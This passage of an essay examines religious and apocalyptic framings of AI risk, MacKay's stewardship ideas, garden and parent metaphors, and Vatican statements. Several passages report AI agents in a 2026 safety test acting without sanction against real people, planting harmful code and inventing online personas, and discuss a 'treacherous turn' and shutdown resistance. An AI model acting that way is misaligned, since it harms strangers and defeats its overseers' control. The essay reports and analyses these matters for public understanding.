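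*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) claims a fuller match between AI and end-times stories. The essay divides these stories into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a supernatural rescue and a utopia. It argues that AI supplies all six, with the researcher who makes superintelligence safe as the rescuer. Thelot also compares the deceptive superintelligence to the Antichrist, whereas the investor Peter Thiel, in his lectures on the Antichrist, associates that role with people who want to stop technology.

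Thelot arrives at this match by combining the hopes of AI optimists with the fears of their opponents. The essay concludes that in both the Christian and the AI story the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary" for paradise. That describes Revelation well, but not the views of people who think AI could kill everyone, since they regard the cataclysm as avoidable and expect no paradise after it.

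### Hope and despair

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied hope and despair about AI in two communities. She found hope at a philosophical society's two-day conference in Britain, where about 60 people discussed transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. One speaker wanted to phase out suffering by modifying people to be happier from birth. He told the young academics in the audience that they should "not just be writing articles in journals". When Singler suggested that the society's search for an ultimate good sounded religious, its members strongly denied it.

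Her example of despair comes from LessWrong. In 2010 a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare would have a reason to punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped build it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them forever. If he was right, anyone who read the argument would be in danger, so people named it Roko's Basilisk, after the monster that kills with a look. Yudkowsky banned the topic, saying the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers.

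Most predictions of AI catastrophe have no divine judgement, but it appears here in a horrible form. Some members recognised Pascal's wager in it, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite penalty should outweigh any finite loss. The usual objection to Pascal also applies. One can just as easily imagine a superintelligence that punishes the people who *did* help to build it, and the opposing threats then give no guidance on whether to help.

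Singler argues that anxiety underlies both the hope and the despair, because people who long for a new world are unhappy with this one. She also treats apocalyptic talk as a call to act, which fits the conference speaker and the forum members who gave money or time to AI safety. But her idea of anxiety is broad enough to cover almost any campaign for improvement. The Basilisk is also a poor guide to what LessWrong members generally feared. It threatens people for failing to build a superintelligence, while Yudkowsky warned against building one carelessly and hoped that Roko's argument was false.

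### Religion as an accusation

In an essay that his investment firm, a16z, published in June 2023, Marc Andreessen used the likeness to attack concern about "AI risk", which he says has become an apocalypse cult. He supports this by adding bracketed references to AI to Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society. He gives AI bans and airstrikes on data centres as the dramatic events that change the world, and AI bans again as the new, purified world that follows. The last substitution is weak because people would still have the same illnesses and the same bosses after a ban.

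Andreessen also argues, without reference to cults, that AI is mathematics and code, that it has no goals because it isn't alive, and that people control it. If he were right, the warnings would be wrong whoever made them. But Wiener's war-gaming program wasn't alive either, and it could still destroy its own side. Andreessen says that questioning people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments should be considered on their merits, but a little later he questions their motives anyway because he finds their position so unscientific.

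Other critics have applied the comparison to Andreessen. Opinio Juris' *Conjuring the End* (2025) describes his own techno-optimism as a "meta-religion", a tale of good and evil in which technology liberates humanity from enemies such as bureaucracy and sustainability. Farrell, in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, says the quarrel between people who want to accelerate AI and people who fear doom resembles a religious schism. He recalls the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon, who two centuries ago proposed a religion of progress with Isaac Newton as its chief saint. If both sides resemble a religion, readers can't use the resemblance to judge which side is right.

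Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism aims to do the most good possible, and longtermism gives great weight to the distant future. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the main claim of their 2024 paper is that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, has its roots in the twentieth-century eugenics movement.

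In the paper, religion is one of four features the movements share. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that Gebru and Torres treat the AI utopia and the AI apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin". Torres details the parallels with religion in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Members of these movements hope to build a heaven themselves and expect AGI to be either a god or a demon, and some pay a company to freeze their bodies for later revival.

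Torres's version of the charge is compatible with the danger being real. Torres, who left evangelical Christianity and then transhumanism, told Religion News Service in *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) that even the best outcome of the race would see humanity "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can design proper safety tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because testers don't know which uses to test. This engineering argument does not depend on AI developers' religious beliefs or interest in space.

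People inside these movements have replied. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions an outsider would find strange, such as that human minds aren't unique and that intelligent life should spread through space. But Brennan compares the two men to Democrats and Republicans, who share a belief in voting and free speech and disagree about nearly everything else. Brennan says atheists have long looked for meaning in improving the world, and if that counts as religion, "I'm all for religion". The philosopher Seth Lazar, quoted by Religion News Service, calls the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and says it leaves out much of the history of AI.

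Brennan's main reply is that the quarrel is about facts. Whether people worry more about AI or the climate depends on whether they think AI might cause extinction within 30 years, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." This is right about large, near risks, since people don't need a theory of future generations to object to dying within 30 years. It is less convincing about small risks. Brennan cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that climate change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction. Given that estimate, Brennan says, someone with ordinary values might give the climate somewhat higher priority, while a longtermist should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Both responses start from the same estimate, so the difference between them must come from philosophy.

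### From "it resembles religion" to "it is false"

Thelot says that AI warnings matter less for policy and more as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties" because they resemble older end-times stories. Geraci does not draw this conclusion from the resemblance. Thelot also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which people expected the world to end.

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief true or false by where it came from. For example, some physicists disliked the Big Bang theory partly because it reminded them of Genesis. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had grown from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The theory did resemble Genesis, but most physicists came to accept it after astronomers reported a faint microwave glow across the whole sky in 1965, which the theory could explain and its main rival could not easily.

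The list of failed dates supports a better argument, that people who predict the end of the world have a terrible record. But predictions of human extinction could hardly have any other record, because nobody would survive to record a success. Thelot also says that most of the claims come from Jewish, Christian and Muslim believers, and a failed reading of Revelation is little evidence against a forecast with a different basis. If resemblance to religious prophecy were enough to dismiss a warning, governments could also dismiss climate scientists who warn of disaster, since they too describe floods, fire and a guilty generation.

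The origin of a belief matters when someone offers the belief itself as evidence. You can't learn a room's temperature from a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees, although the room may well be at 20 degrees. Similarly, if a researcher thinks AI will kill everyone only because he grew up with stories about the Rapture, his opinion should carry no weight, but AI may still be dangerous.

*The credibility of apocalyptic claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more careful argument of this kind. It compares apocalyptic claims by evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers, and suggests that religious narratives have led Ord to overemphasise AI relative to climate change. This is possible, but showing it would require evidence of how Ord reached his estimates. Religious narratives could also have the opposite effect, because a scientist may understate a danger she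 believes in for fear of sounding like a street preacher.

Loss of control is a claim about machines, so the relevant evidence is what machines can do and what they actually do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cybersecurity test. AISI's *Incident Report* says AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts 19 actions. For example, the models tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and invented people online to help with the attack.

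AISI had made misbehaviour easier by giving the models internet access, switching off some safety filters and not telling them to stay offline. At first it didn't know whether the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that its model Claude Mythos 5 was running without its usual cyber safeguards. A few days earlier, the company had reported three other incidents, in which Claude models reached real computer systems because an outside evaluator had misconfigured a test environment.

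In October 2026 AISI published an investigation into why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. AISI treats the attack as an alignment failure, meaning the model did something the people responsible for it had not intended.

Whether or not LessWrong resembles a church, the incident is evidence about both Andreessen's and Yudkowsky's claims. It counts against Andreessen's assurance that people simply control AI. Mythos 5 isn't alive, but it still did things to strangers that nobody had asked it to do. The incident also falls far short of what Yudkowsky predicts. AISI's staff noticed the problem, and the incident does not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s strict definition of loss of control.

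### What the likeness can fairly warn of

A likeness to religion can still be a reason to check for particular faults, such as the belief that the stakes justify anything. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, told Religion News Service that both camps are so confident in their view of AI that they think it "justifies almost anything". In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written that he feared AI would cause extinction. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". Yudkowsky condemned the attack and said that only law could prevent extinction.

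The attack is evidence of how a frightening message may affect a few people who hear it. It is not evidence about whether the message is true, since a true warning could have inspired the same man. Nearly everyone in AI safety denounced the attack, so it is weak evidence about what most believers would do.

Andreessen's best question is what would falsify the claim that AI will kill everyone. Some versions of the claim are hard to test. Thelot, for example, describes the fear of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending. Someone who holds this view might treat both good and bad behaviour as proof of danger, since the good behaviour could be a pretence.

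Probability theory rules that out. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model is dangerous, that a dangerous model would misbehave in 60 percent of tests, and that a safe one would misbehave in 20 percent. If the model misbehaves, she should raise her estimate to about 56 percent. If it behaves well, she should lower it to about 18 percent. She can't raise it in both cases, because her estimate before the test has to equal the average of the two possible estimates afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. She may instead believe that dangerous models hide so well that they misbehave in tests no more often than safe ones. That belief is consistent, but it means that misbehavior isn't evidence of danger either, so she should stop citing it as confirmation.

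Test results are also harder to interpret when nobody knows how the model understood the situation, as AISI found in July. A model that takes a scenario for fiction might misbehave in it but behave well in real use, while one that suspects a test might behave well only until the test is over. Researchers can reduce both problems by building tests that models don't recognise. Someone who fears a treacherous turn should say beforehand what result would reassure her.

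A warning is also hard to judge afterward if people act on it. Nineveh heeded Jonah's warning and survived, and Jonah was furious because he now looked like a false prophet. If governments restrict AI and no disaster follows, supporters of the restrictions will take the credit and opponents will say there was never any danger. Forecasts of smaller steps, such as more capable models interfering more often with attempts to shut them down, are easier to check.

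Optimists need the same discipline. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest viewing AI as a millenarian project because its ultimate goal of matching human intelligence always seems to lie in the future. But AI has still made progress, and some predictions about it have had dates. During the transhumanist conference that Singler attended, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. One speaker was delighted because he had bet another academic on when a machine would do this. He could have lost that bet, but a prediction that the universe will wake up someday has no date by which it could fail.

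## Donald MacKay's stewardship and the garden and parent images

Donald MacKay (1922–1987) was a Scottish physicist and brain researcher who thought Christians had no religious reason to fear science or thinking machines. His arguments about stewardship reflect his earlier work designing control systems.

During the Second World War, MacKay did radar research for the British Admiralty. Haas (1992), in *Donald MacCrimmon MacKay (1922-1987)*, quotes his recollection of designing artificial sense organs for aiming naval guns, work that led him to ask what kind of system the brain was. He belonged to the Ratio Club, a group of young scientists who met over dinner to discuss cybernetics. Alan Turing, another member, called him "the philosophical physicist". In 1960 MacKay moved to Keele University to build a department combining brain science with the study of communication. Norman (2004), in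 *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*, gives his motto as "When short of data, keep mind open, and mouth shut."

### At home in the Father's creation

*Christian Priorities in Science* (MacKay, 1987) is the printed version of a lecture MacKay gave in Oxford in 1985 to Christian scientists from Britain and North America. It concerns science and technology in general, so applying it to AI means extending it.

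MacKay said that many people take the story of Prometheus, with its jealous gods guarding their secrets, to express the religious attitude to science. He thought this attitude pagan. He wanted Christians to have the confidence of "a servant-son at home in his Father's creation" rather than the "craven fear that haunts the unwelcome interloper". He had used a simpler form of the image twenty years earlier in *The Recovery of Harmony*, where he wrote that the Christian scientist "is investigating his Father's world" (MacKay, 1965).

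Unlike a son, who can look into any room of the house without feeling like a burglar, a servant has to account for what he does there. MacKay wanted God's stewards to show initiative as well as diligence, and he thought that a lack of imaginative enterprise let God down. He alludes to the parable of the talents, in which a master punishes a servant who buried the master's money for fear of losing it. Stewardship in this sense does not always favour caution, so a bishop who wants to slow AI down and an executive who wants to build it faster could both quote MacKay.

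Like the apocalyptic writers, MacKay believed that God had fixed the course of history, but he still held people fully responsible for what they did. He rejected the idea that God does part of the work and leaves the rest to humans. He said that nothing happens in *Macbeth* unless Shakespeare writes it, yet nobody would charge Shakespeare as an accessory to the murder.

In 1965 MacKay supported this with an argument about Hamlet. Someone outside the play can state as a fact that Hamlet decides to kill the king. Hamlet can't accept that statement while he is still making up his mind, because believing it would make him different from the Hamlet it describes. MacKay used the argument to defend prayer, but it also works against a common kind of fatalism about technology. The head of an AI company who calls the race inevitable is treating a decision he has yet to make as if it were outside his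 control. The argument is less useful to people who have no part in the decision.

### Babel and the builders' motives

In Genesis 11, people start to build a city and a tower that will reach heaven, and God confuses their language and scatters them. MacKay denied that the story condemns technology. He said the builders' sin was their motive, "an arrogant desire to be independent", and that the Bible disapproves of technical achievement only when it expresses pride. He complained that even C. S. Lewis had equated human mastery of nature with hubris without biblical support. On MacKay's reading, a critic who compares an AI company to Babel can't rely on the size of the project and has to show that the people who run it are motivated by pride.

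The Babel story supports MacKay only in part. The builders say they want to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered, which sounds like vanity mixed with fear. But God's stated reason for stopping them is that nothing they plan will now be impossible for them. That is a worry about capability, and it would apply even if the builders were perfectly humble. It also makes God sound a little like the jealous gods MacKay attributed to the pagans. Eden presents the same difficulty, since God expels Adam and Eve after they gain knowledge so that they will not also eat from the tree of life and live for ever. One can answer that God limits people for their own good, but MacKay's contrast between pagan secrecy and biblical openness is still too neat.

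Judging a technology by its makers' motives is also hard in practice, because outsiders can't inspect those motives and nearly everyone who builds AI claims to have good ones.

### Steering and letting go

Some Christians saw any attempt to shape the future as arrogant, like the building of the Tower of Babel. MacKay cites the theologian Oliver O'Donovan's *Begotten or Made?* (1984) for the view that a good person acts and then trusts God with the results. On this view, someone who keeps trying to direct the results is claiming control over history.

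MacKay replied as an engineer that "act and let go" describes an open-loop system, which takes no account of its results once it has acted, whereas a closed-loop system measures its results and corrects itself. His example is a Christian driving a carload of people to work. The driver keeps watching the road and adjusting the wheel, and it would be "immoral and frivolous" to claim that he would show more faith by letting go. The driver doesn't have total control, as accident statistics show, so he still needs to trust in providence.

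MacKay thought the moral difference was between steering in obedient love and steering in defiance of God, whether a person was steering a car or a whole community. The engineering point may be more useful for AI. Somebody has to watch what a model does and be able to change it, so developers' duties continue after its release. Wiener reached much the same conclusion without theology. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute were doing this kind of work in July 2026 when they noticed the unusual data transfers.

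But feedback helps only if the corrections keep up. Suppose a fault grows by half between inspections and each inspection removes half of it. After one round the fault is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times its original size, and it gradually disappears. If it triples between inspections, the same correction leaves it at 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 times its original size, so it keeps growing even though the inspections are just as careful. The driver also needs a working steering wheel, and loss of control means that he no longer has one. MacKay's example illustrates what a steward has to be able to do, but it can't show that people will be able to do it with AI.

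It also leaves out the passengers' opinion of the driver. MacKay repeats a story from the biologist Peter Medawar about Edwin Chadwick, who campaigned for Britain's Public Health Act of 1848. *The Times* preferred taking its chance with cholera to being "bullied into health". MacKay offers this as an example of foolish hostility to science. He was right about cholera, but the newspaper was partly right about consent. The people in MacKay's car presumably agreed to be driven to work, while most people whom AI affects had no say in who would build it. MacKay's steward answers to God, and MacKay says little in the lecture about how the steward should answer to anyone else.

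### Sin, ignorance and a single error

MacKay says that would-be servants of God have two limitations, sinfulness and finiteness, and that Christians should not confuse them. Sinfulness makes people headstrong and selfish, while finiteness means that even at their best they can consider only a limited number of factors at once. His example is the American Dust Bowl, where farmers ploughed up the plains and the soil blew away. Greedy people might do that, but so might selfless people who wanted to feed the hungry. A conscientious steward might also have sprayed the insecticide DDT over large areas to benefit mankind. MacKay tells Christians to resist the temptation to "ferret around" for a sin behind every disaster.

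Greed and ignorance call for different remedies. Fines and inspections may restrain a company that ignores a known danger, but they do less about dangers nobody has recognised. To handle those, developers need research, small trials and a way to undo what they have done.

It can also provide an excuse, since a company that skipped a safety test could plead that humans are finite. MacKay anticipated this and called selfish disregard of foreseeable risks inexcusable. But what people can foresee depends on how hard they look. The use of DDT, one of his examples, was a less innocent mistake than he suggests, because American government biologists were already warning in the mid-1940s that it killed fish and birds.

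MacKay then warns that people are feeling their way to the controls of a world too complex for them ever to understand fully, and that a bull in a china shop is nothing compared with "the havoc we could wreak by a single well intentioned error." He concludes that people need far more wisdom than they have and should beg God for it. He does not recommend leaving things alone, because "All is far from well" and people may have a duty to act.

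This passage doesn't fit well with the example of the driver. A driver can correct small mistakes because he survives them, but if one mistake wrecks the car, he learns nothing he can use. To avoid errors of that kind, a steward has to do most of the work beforehand and sometimes has to refuse to act. MacKay recommends prayer in his lecture but offers no procedure for deciding when to refuse, so secular readers get a warning but no remedy they can use. The passage also shows that people who talk about stewardship need not be reassuring, since a catastrophe that nobody intended is close to what many AI pessimists fear.

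Later events have weakened MacKay's own example of good intentions gone wrong. He blamed starvation partly on nineteenth-century efforts to save infants without any matching effort to limit births. He thought better farming could be only a short-term remedy while "vast tribes of fertile people" kept doubling the world's population every few decades. Since 1985 the average number of children per woman has fallen by roughly a third worldwide, and harvests have grown faster than the population. MacKay overlooked both possibilities, though he had warned that well-meaning planners overlook things. His phrase about tribes suggests another hazard of thinking like a steward, which is that stewards can easily come to see other people as part of the estate they manage.

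### The garden credited to MacKay

People have credited MacKay with a garden-and-parent metaphor for developing AI. The parent half has a sound basis in his work. The Oxford lecture uses the image of a loving son in his Father's house, and elsewhere MacKay discussed humans as makers of new minds.

No garden image appears in MacKay's Oxford lecture, his 1965 paper, or the two papers in which he discusses artificial minds most fully, from 1952 and 1984. Norman's account of his early career doesn't mention one either. Two other likely sources are his book *Brains, Machines, and Persons* (MacKay, 1980) and a conference paper, *Artificial Intelligence?* (MacKay, 1985), in which he urged Christians to explore what AI could do and not to belittle it to protect human dignity. The published abstracts of both don't mention gardens, though an abstract would be unlikely to include a passing metaphor.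 Until someone finds a page reference, the attribution of the garden wording to MacKay is unconfirmed, and it isn't safe to quote as his.

In the lecture, MacKay quotes the historian Reijer Hooykaas, who saw nature as a work of God "to be admired, studied and managed" rather than a deity to fear. Christianity Today's *Reclaiming the Soul of Science*, describing a book by Nancy Pearcey and Charles Thaxton, makes the same contrast: "Nature is a garden, not a god." A reader could easily confuse the two passages from memory, but there is no evidence that anyone did, and too little data to tell.

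### Tilling and keeping

Christian writers who use the garden image for technology usually take it from Genesis 2:15, where God puts the man in the garden of Eden to till it and keep it. The Hebrew verb for "till", *ʿabad*, is the ordinary word for working and also means to serve. The verb for "keep", *shamar*, means to guard or watch over, and Cain uses a form of it when he asks whether he is his brother's keeper. A gardener has to change the ground as well as protect it, because a garden that is only guarded fills with weeds. Protection matters too, since farmers who tilled without protecting the soil helped cause the Dust Bowl.

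Genesis 1:28, an earlier and harsher verse, tells people to fill the earth and subdue it. An article in Christianity Today paraphrases this as a charge to "fill and steward the earth", and so reads the gentler verse into the harsher one. It finds in the Bible a view of technology that is "neither utopian nor catastrophist". Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* keeps the word "subdue" and is more enthusiastic about AI. It presents AI as a divine gift for that work and looks forward to a populous "garden city" that unaided human intelligence could not run.

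In both cases the world is the garden and AI is one of the gardener's tools. The Faraday Institute's *AI and Gardening* uses the image in the same way. People have used their tools both to nurture "the garden of the world" and to exploit it, and a teacher who plans a better lesson with AI is nurturing her pupils. AI developers who talk about growing a model change the image by making AI the plant, which also changes whom the gardener looks after. Gardeners have no duty to a spade, so they think about the soil and the neighbours, but they may be so proud of a fast-growing plant that they don't notice it is taking the neighbours' light.

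People who rely on Genesis 2:15 should also read the next two verses, in which God forbids the man to eat from one of the trees. The tree is within easy reach, and part of the gardener's job is to leave it alone.

### People as parents of machines

MacKay's servant-son is the child of God, an image of how inventors should behave. It encourages them to explore, but it could also make them careless if they assume that their Father will clear up any mess. MacKay rejected that assumption, calling it a logical absurdity to shrug off any human responsibility on to God. In the other parent image, which MacKay was early to use, people are the parents and AI is the child.

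In November 1952 MacKay read a paper to the Victoria Institute, a Christian learned society in London. *From Mechanism to Mind* (MacKay, 1953) describes an imaginary typewriter with 5,000 keys, each printing a whole English word. At first the machine strikes keys at random and prints nonsense. MacKay proposed improving it by making the chance of each word depend on the words before it. After "eaten my", for example, names of foods should become more likely.

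With two words of context there are 5,000 × 5,000, or 25 million, possible pairs, and each pair needs a weighting for each of 5,000 possible next words, so the machine would need 125 billion weightings. MacKay proposed letting the machine learn them from signals indicating whether its output made sense. Somebody could sit beside it "in much the same way as one would with a child", or the machine could extract its own corrections from a large supply of English text. Today's language models also learn from text to predict what comes next, though they use far more than two words of context and don't store a separate number for every combination.

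J. T. Aitken, a member of the institute, wrote in a comment that a machine that learned from experience would be unlikely to "commit suicide" and would choose whatever was least lethal and most advantageous to itself. He did not present this as a danger, but seventy years later researchers test whether AI models resist being shut down.

MacKay then asked whether "God's licence to men to grow new personalities" applied only to bodies made of protoplasm or also to those made of copper or anything else. He could see no Christian objection to copper, and he recommended "reverent agnosticism" about whether such a machine would have a mind. The verb "grow", which here refers to having children, is the closest he comes to a garden image in any of these texts.

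MacKay (1985) made the point more precisely in *Machines, Brains, and Persons*, a paper he gave in 1984. He argued that creation belongs to God alone, but that God has licensed humans to procreate. Parents don't understand in detail how a child develops in the womb, but if they did, and even if they used genetic engineering to choose the child's characteristics, they would still be procreating. So if people ever brought conscious beings into existence artificially, he argued, that would be "artificial procreation" and would not trespass on God's territory.

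This applies only if the machine is conscious, and MacKay mocked the idea that the AI programs of his day were. He argued that a program that follows rules can display a personality without anybody being there to have it. He compared this to acting. When an actor called Bloggs plays Macbeth, there is only one person on the stage. Suppose Bloggs is instead a secret agent living under cover as "Joe", a bachelor who loves classical music. He improvises so well that people come to know and like Joe, but Joe is not an extra person. MacKay left open whether a machine built on other principles, one that ran physical experiments inside itself as he thought the brain does, could be conscious.

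On MacKay's account, therefore, a chatbot that talks like a curious child gives its developers no reason to consider themselves parents. Language models don't fit neatly into either of his categories, because they run on digital computers but nobody wrote most of their rules by hand. MacKay also addressed whether people *may* make artificial minds, and said much less about how to bring one up.

### Heirs, successors and mothers

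Hans Moravec's comparison of machines to children emphasizes inheritance. In *Mind Children*, he expects machines to work for people for a while and then, like grown children, leave to seek their own fortunes while their aged parents fade away. The comparison makes the end of humanity sound like a normal stage of family life, but in a normal family the grandchildren are human too. Parents can accept their own deaths more easily because people like them will carry on. Moravec's story offers that consolation only to those who already agree that machines are people like us.

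Two Canadian Anglicans have disagreed about this image. Kawuki Mukasa wrote about AI in The Anglican, the newspaper of the diocese of Toronto, and *Before we rewrite theology for AI* replies to him in the same paper. The reply agrees that "We are responsible for what we build" and that it is important to discuss how to shape technology so that it does not magnify injustice or cruelty. It objects to shifting from the language of stewarding tools to that of preparing for humanity's successors, and calls the parent/offspring metaphor "perhaps too powerful".

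The reply makes two objections. The first is that the metaphor assumes AI is in some deep sense alive, which is conjecture. MacKay would have agreed that nobody knows, though he was more relaxed about the possibility. The second is that even if AI did become alive and conscious, Christians could not treat humanity as a "transitional rung in a ladder of intelligence". Parents don't lose their right to live by having a brilliant child, and this objection is the better one because it doesn't depend on settling what consciousness is.

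In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, reversed the parent image by casting AI as the mother and people as the baby. He expects AI to become more intelligent than people. He also contends that it will have to choose between competing values and that people may lose control over how it weighs them, so he proposed giving it maternal instincts. WORLD's *AI is not your mom* quotes him as saying that the only model we have of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby".

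Hinton deserves credit for facing a problem that the other parent images obscure. Human parents can manage a toddler because they are stronger and know more, so the comparison offers little reassurance about a child that becomes stronger and more knowledgeable than they are. But a baby has very limited control over its mother. It can make her get up at three in the morning, but it has no say in where the family lives. Babies also grow up and start to make such decisions for themselves, whereas the humans in Hinton's image might never do so. They would no longer be stewards of anything, and their welfare would depend on somebody having built the maternal instinct correctly beforehand.

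The writer in WORLD, a Christian magazine, shares Hinton's high opinion of mothers but says that selflessness makes no practical sense, so people have to choose it "again and again". If that is right, nobody can build it into an AI once and rely on it afterwards. Hinton could reply that evolution gave mothers strong feelings that make the choice much easier, but he would still have to explain how engineers could produce such feelings, or something as reliable, in a machine. A mother's instinct also favours her own baby, and an AI devoted to one company or country might treat everyone else badly.

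### The trellis and the unknown plant

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. The company hopes the document will work less like a cage than like a trellis, which gives a plant structure and support and leaves it room to grow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, also use the image of growth, but as a warning. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they say that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than craft them.

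Both images start from the fact that engineers choose the training data and the procedure that adjusts a model's billions of numbers, but don't write its behaviour line by line. Nobody can yet fully predict how a model will act by reading these numbers. Anthropic concludes that it should guide the model's growth with explanations and values. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers don't know what they are growing and should stop before it becomes too powerful. Which conclusion is right depends on whether training produces the values developers intend, and whether they could find out in time if it didn't. Describing models as "grown" doesn't settle either question.

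A trellis works because gardeners know their plants. Someone who buys a climbing rose can rely on centuries of experience with a predictable plant, but developers who train a much more capable model have experience only with weaker ones. A trellis also can't stop a plant that grows away from it. Anthropic doesn't rely on the trellis alone, since its constitution also acts as a fence by forbidding some things outright, such as helping anyone make biological weapons.

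### Control, speed and likeness to children

The garden and parent images are most useful for explaining a maker's duty to what it has made. A parent can't disown a daughter for being difficult, and a gardener who plants something in spring has to water it in July. Foerst made the same demand of Victor Frankenstein, who abandoned his creature at once. A company that thought of itself in this way would keep monitoring a model after selling it. But the parent image may also stretch the duty too far. Parents often protect a child who has hurt somebody, whereas a developer whose model attacks strangers ought to side with the strangers and may have to switch the model off. The garden image fits this case better, because gardeners routinely pull plants up.

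The parent image can be badly misleading about control. Good parents intend to lose it, and they give a teenager more freedom each year. A father who still ran his daughter's life when she was 40 would have failed. If developers thought about AI in this way, they could mistake the loss of control for a sign of maturity. A child also becomes independent with a human body and human emotions, among millions of adults who can restrain her if necessary. O'Donovan's title, *Begotten or Made?*, draws on the Christian creed to mark this difference, since people share a nature with the children they beget but not with the things they make.

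Children and AI models also learn differently. In a Templeton Foundation article, the psychologist Alison Gopnik says that large language models mainly detect patterns in large datasets, while young children constantly explore the world and change their minds based on what they find. She would revise her view of AI if a system did this by itself. The difference may narrow, but even a model that explored like a four-year-old would not need affection as a four-year-old does, and that need gives parents much of their influence.

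Both images recommend patience, since gardeners and parents can do little to hurry growth. AI developers, however, can hurry by buying more chips, cutting their tests short or releasing a model early because a rival is about to release one. A child takes about 18 years to reach adult strength, which gives her parents time to discover what she is like. There is also only one of her, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of a model on the day it is released, and any fault its developers have missed will be in every copy.

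## What religious leaders and technology figures have said about AI since 2025

In January 2025 the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education set out a Catholic view of AI in *Antiqua et Nova*. They start from the verse in Genesis in which God puts man in the garden to tend it, and they ask people to use their intelligence in "the stewardship of the created world". Other religious leaders have since used similar language to ask for quite different policies. The investor Peter Thiel has talked about the end of the world to warn against people who want to restrain AI.

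### Responsibility, weapons and idols in *Antiqua et Nova*

The Vatican holds that only human beings are moral agents, so nobody can pass the blame for a decision to a machine. This is hard to apply to AI, because a neural network may reach an answer by steps that nobody can reconstruct. The two departments therefore want somebody to be accountable at each stage of a decision, and laws that hold companies and other organisations accountable for the use of AI and "all its consequences". Taken literally, such laws would hold a company responsible even for results it could not have foreseen. MacKay, who distinguished sin from the limits of human foresight, would probably have wanted an exception for those results, but a broad rule does give companies a reason to try harder to foresee them.

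The Vatican discusses loss of control only briefly. It warns that people's ability to control AI models "may effectively diminish" as the models learn more independently. In the same paragraph, it assures readers that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". That offers little reassurance after the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked strangers' software although nobody had assigned it that goal.

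The Vatican discusses existential risk in the section on war. It reasons that it is "a small step" from machines that kill precisely on their own to machines capable of large-scale destruction, and says that this danger "demands serious attention". It then calls misuse by malicious people the "more immediate and pressing concern", because AI's future abilities are unpredictable while past atrocities give clear warnings. History is a sensible guide to which harms are likely, though a poor one for judging how bad the worst could be.

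The Vatican repeats Pope Francis's call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and strike targets without direct human intervention: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." In arguing for this ban, it also quotes John Paul II, who said people could turn the world "into a garden, or reduce it to a pile of rubble".

The two Vatican departments cite the book of Revelation to express a different fear, that people will put AI in God's place and so end up worshipping themselves. They recall the psalm that mocks idols for having mouths but not speaking, observe that AI at least seems to speak, and refer the reader to Revelation 13:15. In that verse a beast gives breath to an idol so that it can talk, and has everyone who refuses to worship it killed. The idolatry the Vatican fears could happen without any machine rebelling. A perfectly obedient AI would relieve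 the fear of extinction but might make the idolatry worse, because people would have more reason to depend on it.

### Pope Leo's encyclical

Pope Leo XIV addressed AI in an encyclical, a papal letter that ranks well above a note from two Vatican departments. *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, his encyclical on industrial workers. The Vatican released it ten days later.

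In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII rejected socialism but defended workers' associations, a wage that could support a family, and the duty of governments to protect the poor. By choosing the encyclical's anniversary, Leo XIV invites people to compare AI with industrialisation rather than with the last judgment. Industrialisation did great harm, which people slowly reduced through unions, inspectors and laws. Leo XIII was writing 120 years after Richard Arkwright founded his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford, so the precedent is less encouraging for anyone who expects AI to transform society within a decade.

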